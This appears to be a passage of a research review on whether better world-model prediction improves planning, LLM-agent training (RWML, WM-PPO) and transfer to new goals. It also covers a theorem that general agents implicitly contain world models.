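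Two other studies found that prediction and policy evaluation improved together. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) trained a video model's latent codes to be easier to predict. This lowered prediction error by 15% to 24% over long rollouts and in unfamiliar conditions, and raised the correlation with real policy success by up to 0.45. In *Beckmann World Models*, Lee, Agarwal and Suh (2026) reduced the error of 64-frame predictions on PushT by 68% compared with a simple regression model. Their model also estimated policy scores more accurately than the other models they compared.

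### Why planning asks more of a model

A model can rank policies well even if it gets many individual outcomes wrong. Suppose it reports the wrong outcome in 20% of rollouts, regardless of the policy. A policy that really succeeds with probability $p$ then appears to succeed with probability

$$0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.$$

With enough rollouts, the model ranks all policies correctly, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates is exactly 1.

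Suppose a planner uses this model to look for a plan that works, when only 5% of the candidates do. Out of every 100 candidates, the model predicts success for 4 that work and 19 that don't. A planner that picks any of these 23 plans therefore succeeds only about 17% of the time. Simulating each plan several times would help if the errors varied between simulations, but not if the model always made the same mistake about the same plan.

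Ranking also becomes unreliable when the model's errors depend on the policy. This risk is fairly low for a set of existing policies because nobody chose them to exploit the model. It is higher for a policy trained inside the model, which can learn to exploit the model's errors.

Yin and colleagues saw this when they continued training a policy by reinforcement learning inside two of their video models. Training inside the play-trained model raised the policy's real success rate by up to 65%. Inside the demonstration-trained model, the policy began to exploit failures that the model mispredicted, and its real success rate fell. The experiment shows that the choice of training data can determine whether optimisation helps or harms the policy. It doesn't show that a model can rank policies well and still fail under optimisation, because the demonstration-trained model was also worse at ranking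 them.

World-in-World's loop lies between these two uses. It chooses among plans, but a policy suggests only a few, so the loop has less opportunity to find the model's errors than a search over thousands of random action sequences. In active recognition, raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 improved SVD's success rate from 53.36% to 60.98%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the benefit would persist in a much larger search.

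### Three claims about accuracy

Prediction accuracy sometimes matters in video and latent world models. On PushT, the first epoch of further training improved both prediction and planning, and world models that predict failures more accurately give better estimates of policy success. Cheung and He reject only the use of one-step error to rank models.

It is more plausible that accuracy helps the planner only up to a threshold. The TwoRoom results fit this claim, as does the gridworld study described earlier, where success stayed at 97% until the relevant errors became fairly large. The PushT results also fit, but they are too noisy to rule out a small benefit from further accuracy.

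Researchers may also be measuring the wrong kind of accuracy. An average over recorded data can miss errors on failed grasps or on the unusual actions a planner selects. World-in-World's contrast between visual quality and controllability supports this claim, as do the missed grasps in PlayWorld. The claim is compatible with a threshold, because one-step error could stop mattering while errors over longer rollouts still limit the agent.

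Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to settling this question. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveys 160 benchmarks for robots, other embodied agents and world models. It finds that 113 measure success in closed-loop tasks, 43 measure the quality of predictions or generated videos, and only 4, including World-in-World and WorldArena, turn predictions into actions and score the result. Only 11 of the 160 explicitly compare agents that use a world model with policies that choose actions directly. The survey concludes that researchers can't yet say whether prediction gives robots an advantage over direct policies.

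To decide between the claims, researchers could train models with widely different errors on a task where the planner succeeds about half the time. For each model, they would measure one-step error, rollout error on recorded actions, and rollout error on the plans the planner chooses. The last measure requires carrying out the chosen plans in full, in the real environment or a simulator, including those the agent would normally abandon after one action. Cheung and He suggest rollout-level measurement as the next step.

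The same planner should also run with the true simulator, which shows how much success perfect prediction would allow. The claims then lead to different expectations:

| Claim | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy never matters | Success is unrelated to all three errors, and the true simulator gives no advantage. |
| Accuracy matters up to a threshold | Success rises as error falls, then levels off near the score with the true simulator. |
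| Researchers measure the wrong accuracy | Among models with the same one-step error, success rises as error on the chosen plans falls. |

The experiment would need far more episodes than usual. If two models each succeed about half the time, researchers need roughly 1,600 independent episodes per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in success rate, though testing both models on the same episodes would reduce this number. Researchers should also repeat the test with a second planning cost. If the true simulator scores poorly with one cost and well with the other, the first cost is limiting the agent, and more accurate prediction would not fix that.

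## Does better prediction help language-model agents act?

At each step of a task, a language-model agent reads the task, its recent history and the latest observation, then writes some reasoning followed by an action such as "open microwave 1". Ordinary pretraining teaches a language model to predict how text continues, but doesn't directly teach it what its own actions will lead to. Several research groups therefore also train agents to predict the next observation, expecting that agents that can predict the results of their actions will choose better ones.

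One such method is RWML, from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026). It trains on recorded transitions:

1. The language model receives the history, the current observation and the action taken, and writes several predictions of the next observation.
2. A second network turns each prediction and the true observation into vectors. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if its vector is close enough to the true one, and 0 otherwise.
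3. Reinforcement learning makes the predictions that scored above their group's average more likely.

The same language model then performs tasks, prompted for an action instead of a prediction. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) quote RWML's published gain in success rate, from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can.

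Prediction is used here only in training, where it affects behaviour by changing the weights that the agent also uses to act. No planner queries the model, unlike in the original mismatch experiments. The same training could change the agent in other ways, so a higher success rate doesn't show that better prediction caused the improvement.

### Training on the wrong observations

Che and colleagues tested this by training a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 20,000 transitions with three kinds of reward:

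- With true targets, as in RWML, a prediction earns a reward for matching what actually happened.
- With mismatched targets, it earns a reward for matching a real observation from a different transition.
- With coin-flip rewards, it earns 1 or 0 at random, whatever it contains.

They compared the three trained agents with the untrained model. To measure prediction accuracy, they had another language model judge predictions for 1,200 new transitions. The judge checked whether each prediction described the action's effect correctly, and ignored details the agent could not have predicted, such as the contents of a drawer it had just opened.

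Each agent attempted every task 64 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks, and pass@64 is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in 64 attempts. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both, but the two scores can differ widely. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each task on any attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and an expected pass@64 of about 96%.

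The table gives the results on ALFWorld. In one version of the test, the prompt lists the possible actions at each step. In the other, the agent has to write a valid command itself.

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Pass@1, actions listed | Pass@64, actions listed | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% | 52.9% |
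| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% | 70.8% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 74.1% |

When actions were listed, training on true targets more than tripled single-attempt success, in line with RWML's published gain. But training on mismatched targets raised success nearly as much, although it made the agent's predictions much worse than the untrained model's. Even the coin flips produced almost three quarters of the gain.

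Correct targets helped somewhat when agents had one attempt per task and a list of actions, beating mismatched targets by 2.8 points and coin flips by 6.9. The advantage over mismatched targets disappeared when agents had eight attempts per task. Che and colleagues also shuffled the rewards among the predictions in each group, so that a prediction could receive the reward earned by another. This lowered success with true targets from 37.3% to 28.4%. Depending on the comparison, the targets' correctness accounts for between a tenth and a third of the 25.8-point gain.

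The comparison with mismatched targets probably gives the lowest estimate because those targets are still real observations, from which the agent can learn which objects exist in ALFWorld and how the environment describes events. Coin flips are also an imperfect control, because training on them raised prediction accuracy by 7 points, more than half the gain from true targets.

The effect of random rewards on success is surprising because, on average, they favour no prediction over another. The effect is unlikely to be a fluke of one training run. Two agents trained on shuffled rewards, which also carry no information about individual predictions, reached success rates of 28.4% and 31.7%, close to the 30.4% reached with coin-flip rewards.

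### Where correct targets seemed to hurt

When the agents had no list of actions, the one trained on true targets did worst of the three trained agents. Its commands failed at 65% of steps, compared with 50% for the agent trained on mismatched targets. Che and colleagues conclude that more accurate prediction does not ensure an agent writes commands the environment will accept.

It is less clear whether correct targets cause harm. Che and colleagues report no repeated runs of any training condition, and their confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between runs. The three agents trained on coin flips or shuffled rewards give a rough idea of how much runs can differ. Without listed actions, their pass@1 ranged from 6.2% to 14.3% and their pass@64 from 44.9% to 74.1%. The agent trained on true targets scored within both ranges.

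A second method, which trains the agent to imitate a copy of itself that has already seen the next observation, did not show the same harm. Without listed actions, pass@1 was almost the same whether the copy saw true observations (4.8%) or mismatched ones (4.9%), and the agent trained with true observations solved more tasks within 64 attempts (44.9% compared with 40.2%). With listed actions, pass@1 was 29.3% for true observations and 26.7% for mismatched ones, similar to RWML's results.

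These agents did too poorly on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, for its results to be very informative. True targets nearly doubled prediction accuracy, from 36.7% to 71.7%, but pass@1 rose only from 0.7% to 1.7%. Pass@1 was 1.1% with mismatched targets and 1.3% with coin flips. On pass@64, true targets scored lowest, at 11.5%, compared with 14.5% for mismatched targets and 16.0% for coin flips.

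### What the training changed

Che and colleagues attribute the gains to a change in how the agents choose actions. In ALFWorld with listed actions, the untrained model considered two or more alternatives at 7.7% of the sampled steps, compared with 12.3% after training on true targets and 12.7% after training on coin flips. The trained agents also got stuck less. Agents trained with the three kinds of reward spent 2% to 3% of their steps repeating a cycle of observations and actions, compared with 24.7% for the untrained model.

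In one ALFWorld episode, trying an action mattered more than correctly predicting its result. An agent trained on mismatched targets wrongly reasoned that heating an apple in the microwave would not work. It considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway and completed the task.

The reduction in looping is large, but the evidence for wider consideration is weaker. It rests on 300 steps per agent, so the rise from 7.7% to 12.3% could be due to chance. Much of the improvement may simply come from fewer failed actions. Even with the possible actions listed, the untrained model failed to carry out an action at 63% of steps, and training reduced this to between 14% and 20%. Fewer failures leave an agent more of its 30 steps to make progress, which can improve its results a great deal even if it hasn't learned to foresee anything.

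The audit also doesn't test whether training on correct prediction targets gives agents a better starting point for later reinforcement learning. According to *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RWML is a stage that comes before reinforcement learning on the task itself, but Che and colleagues tested the agents without that later stage. They cite one result in favour of such a benefit, from *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, in which Gupta, Conklin and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the states of a Rubik's cube. Models whose internal activity encoded the cube's state more accurately gained more from later reinforcement learning.

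The next observation may also be a poor training target, even if prediction is useful. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) describes a method that asks the agent what it understands and what it is unsure of, then builds training targets from the answers. The method consistently outperformed next-observation training in text environments. A test with mismatched versions of the new targets would show how much of the advantage comes from their content.

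### Using predictions to compare actions

Gao and colleagues give prediction a direct role in training the agent. Their method, WM-PPO, extends Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) with a separate world model. The policy, the world model and a critic (a learned value function that estimates the chance of success) are all built on the same frozen language model with 4 billion parameters, but each has its own trainable weights. Training works as follows:

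1. At each step the policy proposes four actions and executes the first.
2. The world model predicts the observation that each distinct action would lead to.
3. The critic estimates the chance of success from each predicted result.
4. Training makes the action with the highest estimate more likely and the others less likely. The strength of this adjustment depends on how well similar comparisons have matched real outcomes.

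In the full method, the average of the four estimates also helps train the critic. After training, the policy acts without the world model. Because the policy and the world model have separate weights, prediction training can affect the policy only through the predictions. This removes the main ambiguity that Che and colleagues found in RWML.

Gao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a world model loses if it stops learning while the policy moves on to new states. They compared a fixed world model with one that kept learning from the agent's latest transitions, using the simpler version of WM-PPO, without the extra training for the critic. On ScienceWorld, the updated model predicted 84% to 86% of observations exactly throughout training, while the fixed model's accuracy fell from 81% to 68%. Each model was scored on the states that its own policy visited, so the test states differed.

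The loss of accuracy made the fixed model much worse at comparing actions. In the second half of training, when the critic strongly preferred one of two actions whose real outcomes differed, the preferred action was better in 88% to 93% of cases with the updated model and 53% to 64% with the fixed model.

The table shows the policy's success when it acts alone. Each iteration is a round of 256 episodes followed by training. The fixed model's row reports one training run per environment, and the other rows average three runs.

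| Training method | ScienceWorld, iteration 60 | ALFWorld, iteration 36 | ALFWorld, iteration 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated world model | 47.2% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Fixed world model | 38.7% | 76.3% | 93.4% |
| No comparison of proposed actions | 40.8% | 78.5% | 87.3% |
| Comparison without predicted observations | 46.1% | 84.4% | – |

On ScienceWorld, all three runs with the updated model beat the run with the fixed one, which did no better than training without comparing proposed actions. But the runs with the updated model also took more real steps, about 130,000 compared with 108,000. After 99,000 steps they had reached 41.1%, so with similar amounts of experience the gap is closer to 2 points than 8.

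On ALFWorld, the version with the updated model led by 12 points at iteration 36, when both versions had taken nearly the same number of steps. By iteration 55, the version with the fixed model scored slightly higher. Updating the model therefore made learning faster on ALFWorld but did not improve the final result.

The method in the last row of the table trains a network to estimate the chance of success directly from the current state and the proposed action, without predicting the next observation. Its results challenge the case for prediction because they are close to those of the updated world model, and the runs of the two methods overlap in both environments. The full version of WM-PPO did reach 52.9% on ScienceWorld, but Gao and colleagues did not give the direct method the same extra training for its critic.

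### Choosing actions at decision time

In a separate test on ALFWorld, more accurate predictions went with better choices. Gao and colleagues kept a PPO-trained policy fixed and let the critic choose among the policy's four proposed actions, based on their predicted results. The success rate was 61.7% with an untrained language model as the world model, 66.4% with a trained one, and 70.4% with the real next observations in place of predictions. A majority vote among the four proposals gave 56.9%.

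Part of the remaining gap between the trained model and the real environment comes from the list of possible actions, which a real step updates but the world model doesn't predict. When the critic was given the real observation with the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with the trained model. Better prediction of the observation alone might therefore not help this policy much.

Gao and colleagues also tested PaW, which, like RWML, trains the policy itself to predict observations, but does so alongside PPO. On ALFWorld, PaW reached 85.4% at iteration 36, while PPO alone reached 63.5% with a similar amount of experience. On ScienceWorld, PaW reached 35.6%, below PPO's 39.3%, even with the best of three weights on the prediction loss. With the weight from the original paper, the policy gradually stopped writing its actions in the required format, and success fell to 6%. Each PaW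 result comes from a single run. The gain on ALFWorld also can't be attributed to better prediction, because there was no control run with mismatched targets.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test would vary only the accuracy of the predictions. For methods like RWML and PaW, this means comparing several runs with true targets to several with mismatched ones. The runs should have the same number of updates that change the model, because a group of predictions that all earn the same reward doesn't change it. Researchers should start from an agent that already writes valid commands, so that learning to write them doesn't hide the effect of prediction. They should then train every version on the task reward to see whether correct targets help at that stage.

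Researchers could train several copies of a separate world model to different levels of accuracy and use each to compare the same proposed actions. They should measure accuracy on all of those actions, including the ones the agent doesn't take. The real environment would again stand in for a perfect model, and comparison with a direct estimate of each action's value would show whether predicting observations is worth the extra compute. WM-PPO used roughly three to four times as many GPU-hours per iteration as PPO. Gao and colleagues' decision-time test is the closest to this design, but it compares only an untrained model, a trained model and the real environment, all on ALFWorld.

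## Can a model shaped by one reward serve another goal?

Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for carrying parcels to an office quickly. Some floors have red walls and others blue, but the colour affects neither the robot's movement nor its reward. Two situations that differ only in wall colour therefore have the same rewards, values and best actions. A model trained only on those quantities can give both situations the same latent state $z$ without losing accuracy on any of them, which leaves more capacity for things that do affect deliveries.

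The owner then changes the goal. On red floors the robot must leave the parcel in the left room, on blue floors in the right room, and it gets one attempt. The planner scores each plan from $z$ and the planned actions alone. Both kinds of floor produce the same $z$, so the planner goes left with the same probability $q$ on both. If half the floors are red, the success rate is

$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12.$$

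Searching more deeply or telling the planner the exact new rule doesn't help, because the rule takes the wall colour as an input and $z$ doesn't contain it. A model trained to predict camera images would probably keep the colour, since walls fill much of each frame, and the robot could then succeed every time.

Under the old reward, the model can drop the colour but doesn't have to. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) points out that different world models can produce the same values and optimal policies.

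### How much retraining could restore

The cost of adapting the robot depends on where the colour was lost:

- If a trace of the colour survives in $z$, a small readout trained on labelled examples may be enough. Singh recovered TwoRoom positions from latent codes with 350 examples.
- If $z$ contains no trace of it, a new reward predictor on top of $z$ will stay at 50%, however much data it gets. The designer has to retrain the encoder.
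- If the robot saved its camera images, the designer can label them with the new reward and retrain the encoder without any new driving.
- If the robot saved only the latent states, or its camera records in black and white, it has to collect new data.

A model trained to predict avoids the first three of these problems if it has kept the colour. It still needs new data when the new goal is in a part of the building that the robot has never visited.

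### MuZero's model on unfamiliar policies

A new goal usually requires a new policy, so a reusable model must make accurate predictions for policies other than the one that gathered its data. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested this for MuZero, whose model learns only to predict rewards, values and the policy found by search. They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the environment gave.

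The model's errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with length, even when it was evaluating the policy that had gathered the data and the sequences were no longer than those used in training. Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in cartpole, and of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. On cartpole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate when used to evaluate policies that the same agent learned later.

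These errors limited planning. In one test, He and colleagues made MuZero's search rely on the learned model alone by removing the policy network that guides it and replacing the value network's estimates with random rollouts in the model. The search worked to some extent on cartpole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. They conclude that the policy network normally keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. With a new goal, the policy network would still favour actions that earned the old reward.

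The reward never changed in these experiments, so they test transfer to new policies but not to new goals. They also can't show that MuZero's loss caused the errors, because any learned model tends to become less accurate away from its training data, and the experiments included no model trained on prediction for comparison. He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction or latent prediction might generalise better when data are scarce, but leave this for future work.

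### New levels and new tasks

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) did compare losses in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained MuZero with and without an added prediction loss on 500 levels of each of 16 games from the Procgen benchmark, then tested the agents on new levels. Each game's goal stays the same from level to level, but the layout and appearance change. With scores scaled so that 0 is the minimum and 1 is the maximum possible, MuZero alone averaged 0.50. Adding image reconstruction raised the average to 0.57, and adding next-latent prediction instead raised it to 0.64. A contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell which future frames could follow the present one, gave 0.63.

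Among agents that scored equally well on the training levels, those with a prediction loss generally did better on new ones, so higher training scores don't fully explain the advantage. The added loss made little difference, however, when there were only 10 training levels.

Anand and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct the game's images from MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder influence those states. In one game, Chaser, the states predicted five steps ahead no longer contained the precise position of the player's character. Adding the reconstruction loss to MuZero's training preserved this information. The character's position is relevant to the reward, so reward-based training can lose even information that the task requires.

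The next experiments used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. The agents trained on 10 tasks (ML-10) or 45 tasks (ML-45) and were then tested on tasks they had never seen, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of practice.

| Training tasks | Test on new tasks | Q-learning (model-free) | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
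| 10 | After practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 | No practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | After practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts on its 10 training tasks but only 26.5% on new ones. Reconstruction did not narrow this gap. It slightly raised success after practice, but showed no benefit when Anand and colleagues counted failures over the whole practice period.

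This result counts against the view that adding prediction makes a model reusable. But the test was harder than the robot's change of goal, because the agents had to discover the new reward function by exploring. Anand and colleagues suggest that this exploration may have been the main obstacle. They also mention the agents' short memory, training data biased towards the old tasks, and a model that over-represents features relevant to those tasks. Of these possible causes, only the over-representation comes from the reward-based loss.

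*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, the two Atari world models described earlier, on Breakout and Pong. Linear readouts recovered object positions and scores from both models' internal states. Shifting those states along the directions found by the readouts changed the models' predictions accordingly, so the models use this information. Zhang used different games and a different kind of readout from Anand and colleagues, so the contrast with MuZero is only suggestive.

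An agent can also learn a good deal about its environment from reward alone. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studied a model-free agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. By changing one feature of a state at a time, it found that the agent's value function captured when a diamond can be collected and how food and water affect health. All of these affect the reward, so the finding is consistent with the example of the robot that learns its routes but not the colour of the walls.

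### Reusing models trained without a task reward

For decades, researchers have reused dynamics models for new rewards. According to the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Atkeson and Santamaria first described this in 1997. They changed the reward of a pendulum task after 100 trials, and the model-based approach adapted with less new data.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a latent world model on recorded movements in a two-room environment and used it to plan routes to goal images. They then switched the agent's task to avoiding a pursuer by reversing the sign of the planning cost, so that the planner maximised distance instead of minimising it. Without further training, the agent evaded the pursuer better than HILP, a model-free method designed to handle new tasks. In a separate test with mazes, the model trained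 on as few as five layouts could plan in new ones, while the model-free methods failed.

The reusable world model did worse on the original task than five model-free methods. With plentiful, good data, it reached 79.6% of goals in the two-room environment, compared with 86% to 100% for the others. Planning was also about 100 times slower.

The pursuit test is an easy case for reuse because both tasks depend on position. It doesn't show what would happen if the new task depended on something the old one ignored. Sobal and colleagues also used only simple navigation tasks, and they compared their model with model-free methods rather than with a world model trained on reward.

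Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, apply the same idea to robot policies that take images and instructions as input. Their world model learns from varied behaviour that isn't tied to a particular task, and an off-the-shelf vision-language model judges whether an imagined attempt succeeded. Designers can then train the policy for a new task on imagined rollouts without retraining either model. The method also filters out unreliable rollouts, since a reusable world model can still make errors.

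### Curiosity as the first reward

In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) gave MuZero a next-latent prediction loss and first let it explore Crafter for 150 million steps with a curiosity reward instead of a task reward. At each step, the agent tried to predict the output of a fixed, random network applied to the current image. Its prediction error was the reward, so unfamiliar images gave higher rewards.

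They then switched to the game's own reward for 1 million steps. The score combines the success rates on 22 achievements:

| Before the task | During the task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based exploration | Model-based | 16.4 |
| Model-based exploration | Model-free | 8.8 |
| Model-free exploration | Model-based | 6.2 |
| Model-free exploration | Model-free | 6.7 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 |

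The comparison with the agent that had no exploration phase is unfair because the other agents had 150 million extra steps. The gap between 16.4 and 6.2 is more informative, though the model-based explorer also reached more of the game and so saw different data. Walker and colleagues also reset parts of the best agent before the task began. Resetting the dynamics model lowered performance, and resetting the policy as well lowered it further, so some of what carried over was behaviour rather than knowledge of the dynamics.

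The benefit was smaller on other tasks. On nine tasks with a simulated robot at a desk, exploration sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. On Meta-World tasks with unfamiliar objects, it helped only slightly and only early in training.

Curiosity is still a reward, and it shaped this model's value predictions. Unlike the delivery reward, it can depend on wall colour, because a new colour changes the image and so can change the random network's output. Training on curiosity would therefore encourage the model to represent the colour, at least while it was unfamiliar. How well a model can be reused for another goal probably depends on how much of the environment affects its first reward.

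### Training on prediction and reward together

A designer who wants both specialisation and reuse can add the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

When capacity is limited, the weight $\beta$ on the task loss affects what the model keeps. Suppose the robot's latent state has room for one more variable. Storing the wall colour would lower the prediction loss by 0.02 and leave the task loss unchanged. Storing the parcel's weight, which the camera can't see, would lower the task loss by 0.005 and leave the prediction loss unchanged. Minimising the total loss keeps the colour only if $0.02 > 0.005\beta$, or $\beta < 4$.

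Adding a prediction loss doesn't guarantee an accurate model. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) finds that TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, which combine prediction and task losses, can earn high rewards even when their latent rollouts are inaccurate after just a few steps. The paper suggests that the task losses may permit shortcuts that work only for the trained task, or that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for a poor dynamics model. Either would be a problem for a designer who kept the dynamics model and replaced the rest.

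*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) tests reuse more directly. It combines 24 curiosity-like objectives with three ways of learning the latent state in Dreamer. For some tests, the researchers kept the trained world model and its recorded data but reset the task-specific parts. Reconstruction was particularly effective when the agent had to act from images without practice on the new task. Models without reconstruction were competitive after a little practice, which fits the idea that retraining can restore some of what a model leaves out.

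Another option is to separate the two kinds of information. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) restricts the reward predictor to a set of symbolic variables within the latent state, while reconstruction uses the whole state. The model can then adapt to any new reward defined over the same symbols without more experience. This would help the delivery robot only if wall colour were one of the symbols.

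Supporters of decision-aware training can point to *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026). It trains deliberately minimal, task-specific models and reports that the resulting policies generalise to unseen tasks in control and robot manipulation. Its agent probes the environment to find the factors that matter for control. A small model can transfer well when new tasks combine those factors in new ways, but it doesn't help when a new task depends on a factor that none of the training tasks used.

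### What an overseer could read from the model

According to Wei and colleagues, one advantage of model-based agents is that designers can inspect their decisions, which may help them find the causes of failures. Inspection works only if the model represents what the designer wants to check. The consequences below are inferred from the studies of transfer, which did not test oversight.

The overseer of the delivery robot might want to know whether a plan will take the robot past a lit warning light. If the light never affected the reward, a reward-shaped model may not represent it, and the overseer couldn't use the model's predictions to find out. The proposals for a Scientist AI and for guaranteed safe AI would face the same difficulty.

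Prediction loss penalises a model only slightly for failing to represent the light. If the light covers four pixels of a 64 by 64 image and is on in one frame in 100, always predicting that it is off adds only about 0.00001 to the mean squared error, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) cites a related finding that prediction losses can favour irrelevant but easily predicted variables that persist over time.

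A variable missing from the model is easier to detect than one the model predicts inaccurately. If the latent state contains no trace of the light, a readout trained on labelled images will do no better than guessing. If the model encodes the light but predicts its future state incorrectly, the readout may work on real images and still fail on predicted ones. The overseer therefore has to test the readout on rollouts, including some where the light comes on. In agents like TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3, if the policy and value networks compensate for errors in the rollout, the rollout may also be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

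Designers could add a loss for each variable an overseer cares about. Training would then favor keeping information about the warning light, but only if someone had listed the light beforehand.

### A test with withheld goals

None of these studies fairly compares reward-trained and prediction-trained world models on new goals. Anand and colleagues kept the agent the same and changed the loss, but their agents had to discover the new reward. Sobal and colleagues gave their agents the new goal but didn't test a reward-trained world model.

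A better experiment would train several models with the same architecture and number of parameters on the same recorded data, so that the choice of loss could not change what the agent sees. One model would learn from prediction alone, one from the values of a single task, one from the values of many tasks and one from a mixed loss. The researchers would then supply the reward function for each of several goals withheld from training and use the same planner with every model.

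Some of the goals withheld from training should depend only on variables that mattered to the training rewards, and others on variables those rewards ignored. On the decision-aware view, a value-trained model should do at least as well as a prediction-trained one on the first kind when capacity is tight, while on the prediction-first view it should fail on the second kind. Repeating the test after increasing amounts of retraining would show how much is needed to fix those failures.

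The results should list the success rate for each goal. A model that succeeds 70% of the time on all ten goals has the same average as one that always succeeds on seven and never on the other three. If those three goals are the ones that depend on wall colour, the average would hide the difference the experiment was meant to measure.

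## Do general agents end up with an accurate world model?

An agent trained for one reward can ignore whatever doesn't affect that reward, but an agent that can reach many different goals has less freedom to do so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at enough multi-step goals, one can recover the environment's transition probabilities from its choices, to within a known error. The proof doesn't depend on the agent's architecture or training, so it also covers model-free agents.

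### Goal depth and failure rate

The theorem concerns environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The dynamics stay the same over time, the agent sees the full state, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of a reward, and its deterministic policy chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals chain several sub-goals in a fixed order, and the depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the option more likely to work.

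The failure rate $\delta$ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

Let $p$ be the true probability $M(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Theorem 1 states that, for every such transition and any $n$ above 1, the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ with

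$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3. To estimate this number from the agent's behaviour, a tester gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can turn left, then push the door 25 times, and succeed if the door opens at most $k$ times. Or it can turn right, then push 25 times, and succeed if the door opens more than $k$ times. The agent can't influence how often the door opens, so its best first move is the turn with the higher chance of success.

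The door opens at most 6 times with probability 0.34 and at most 7 times with probability 0.51. An optimal agent therefore chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 or less, and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7 or more. The tester sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability that the door opens on a single try as 7/25, or 0.28.

An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other, which is true when $k$ is 6 or 7. For every other $k$, one alternative is more than twice as likely as the other, so even this agent has to choose it. The agent therefore first chooses "at most $k$" when $k$ is 6, 7 or 8, and the tester's estimate lies between 0.24 and 0.32.

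Each push uses two sub-goals, one for pushing the door and one for the required outcome, and the first move adds one more. A test with 25 pushes therefore has depth 51. At this depth, Theorem 1 gives the following limits:

| True probability | Failure rate | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only 1% as often as the best policy still reveals a probability of 0.5 to within 0.10 if it maintains that rate up to a depth of 5,001.

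In the last row of the table, the possible error is twice the probability itself. If the door opens with probability 0.01, it stays shut through all 25 pushes 78% of the time, so the agent makes the same choices as it would if the door never opened. The same is true for any probability below about 2.7%. With this kind of goal, the tester needs 69 pushes to distinguish a probability of 1 in 100 from zero, and 693 pushes (a depth of 1,387) to distinguish 1 in 1,000. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents to check whether the agents' plans are safe, but a model extracted this way could leave out rare accidents.

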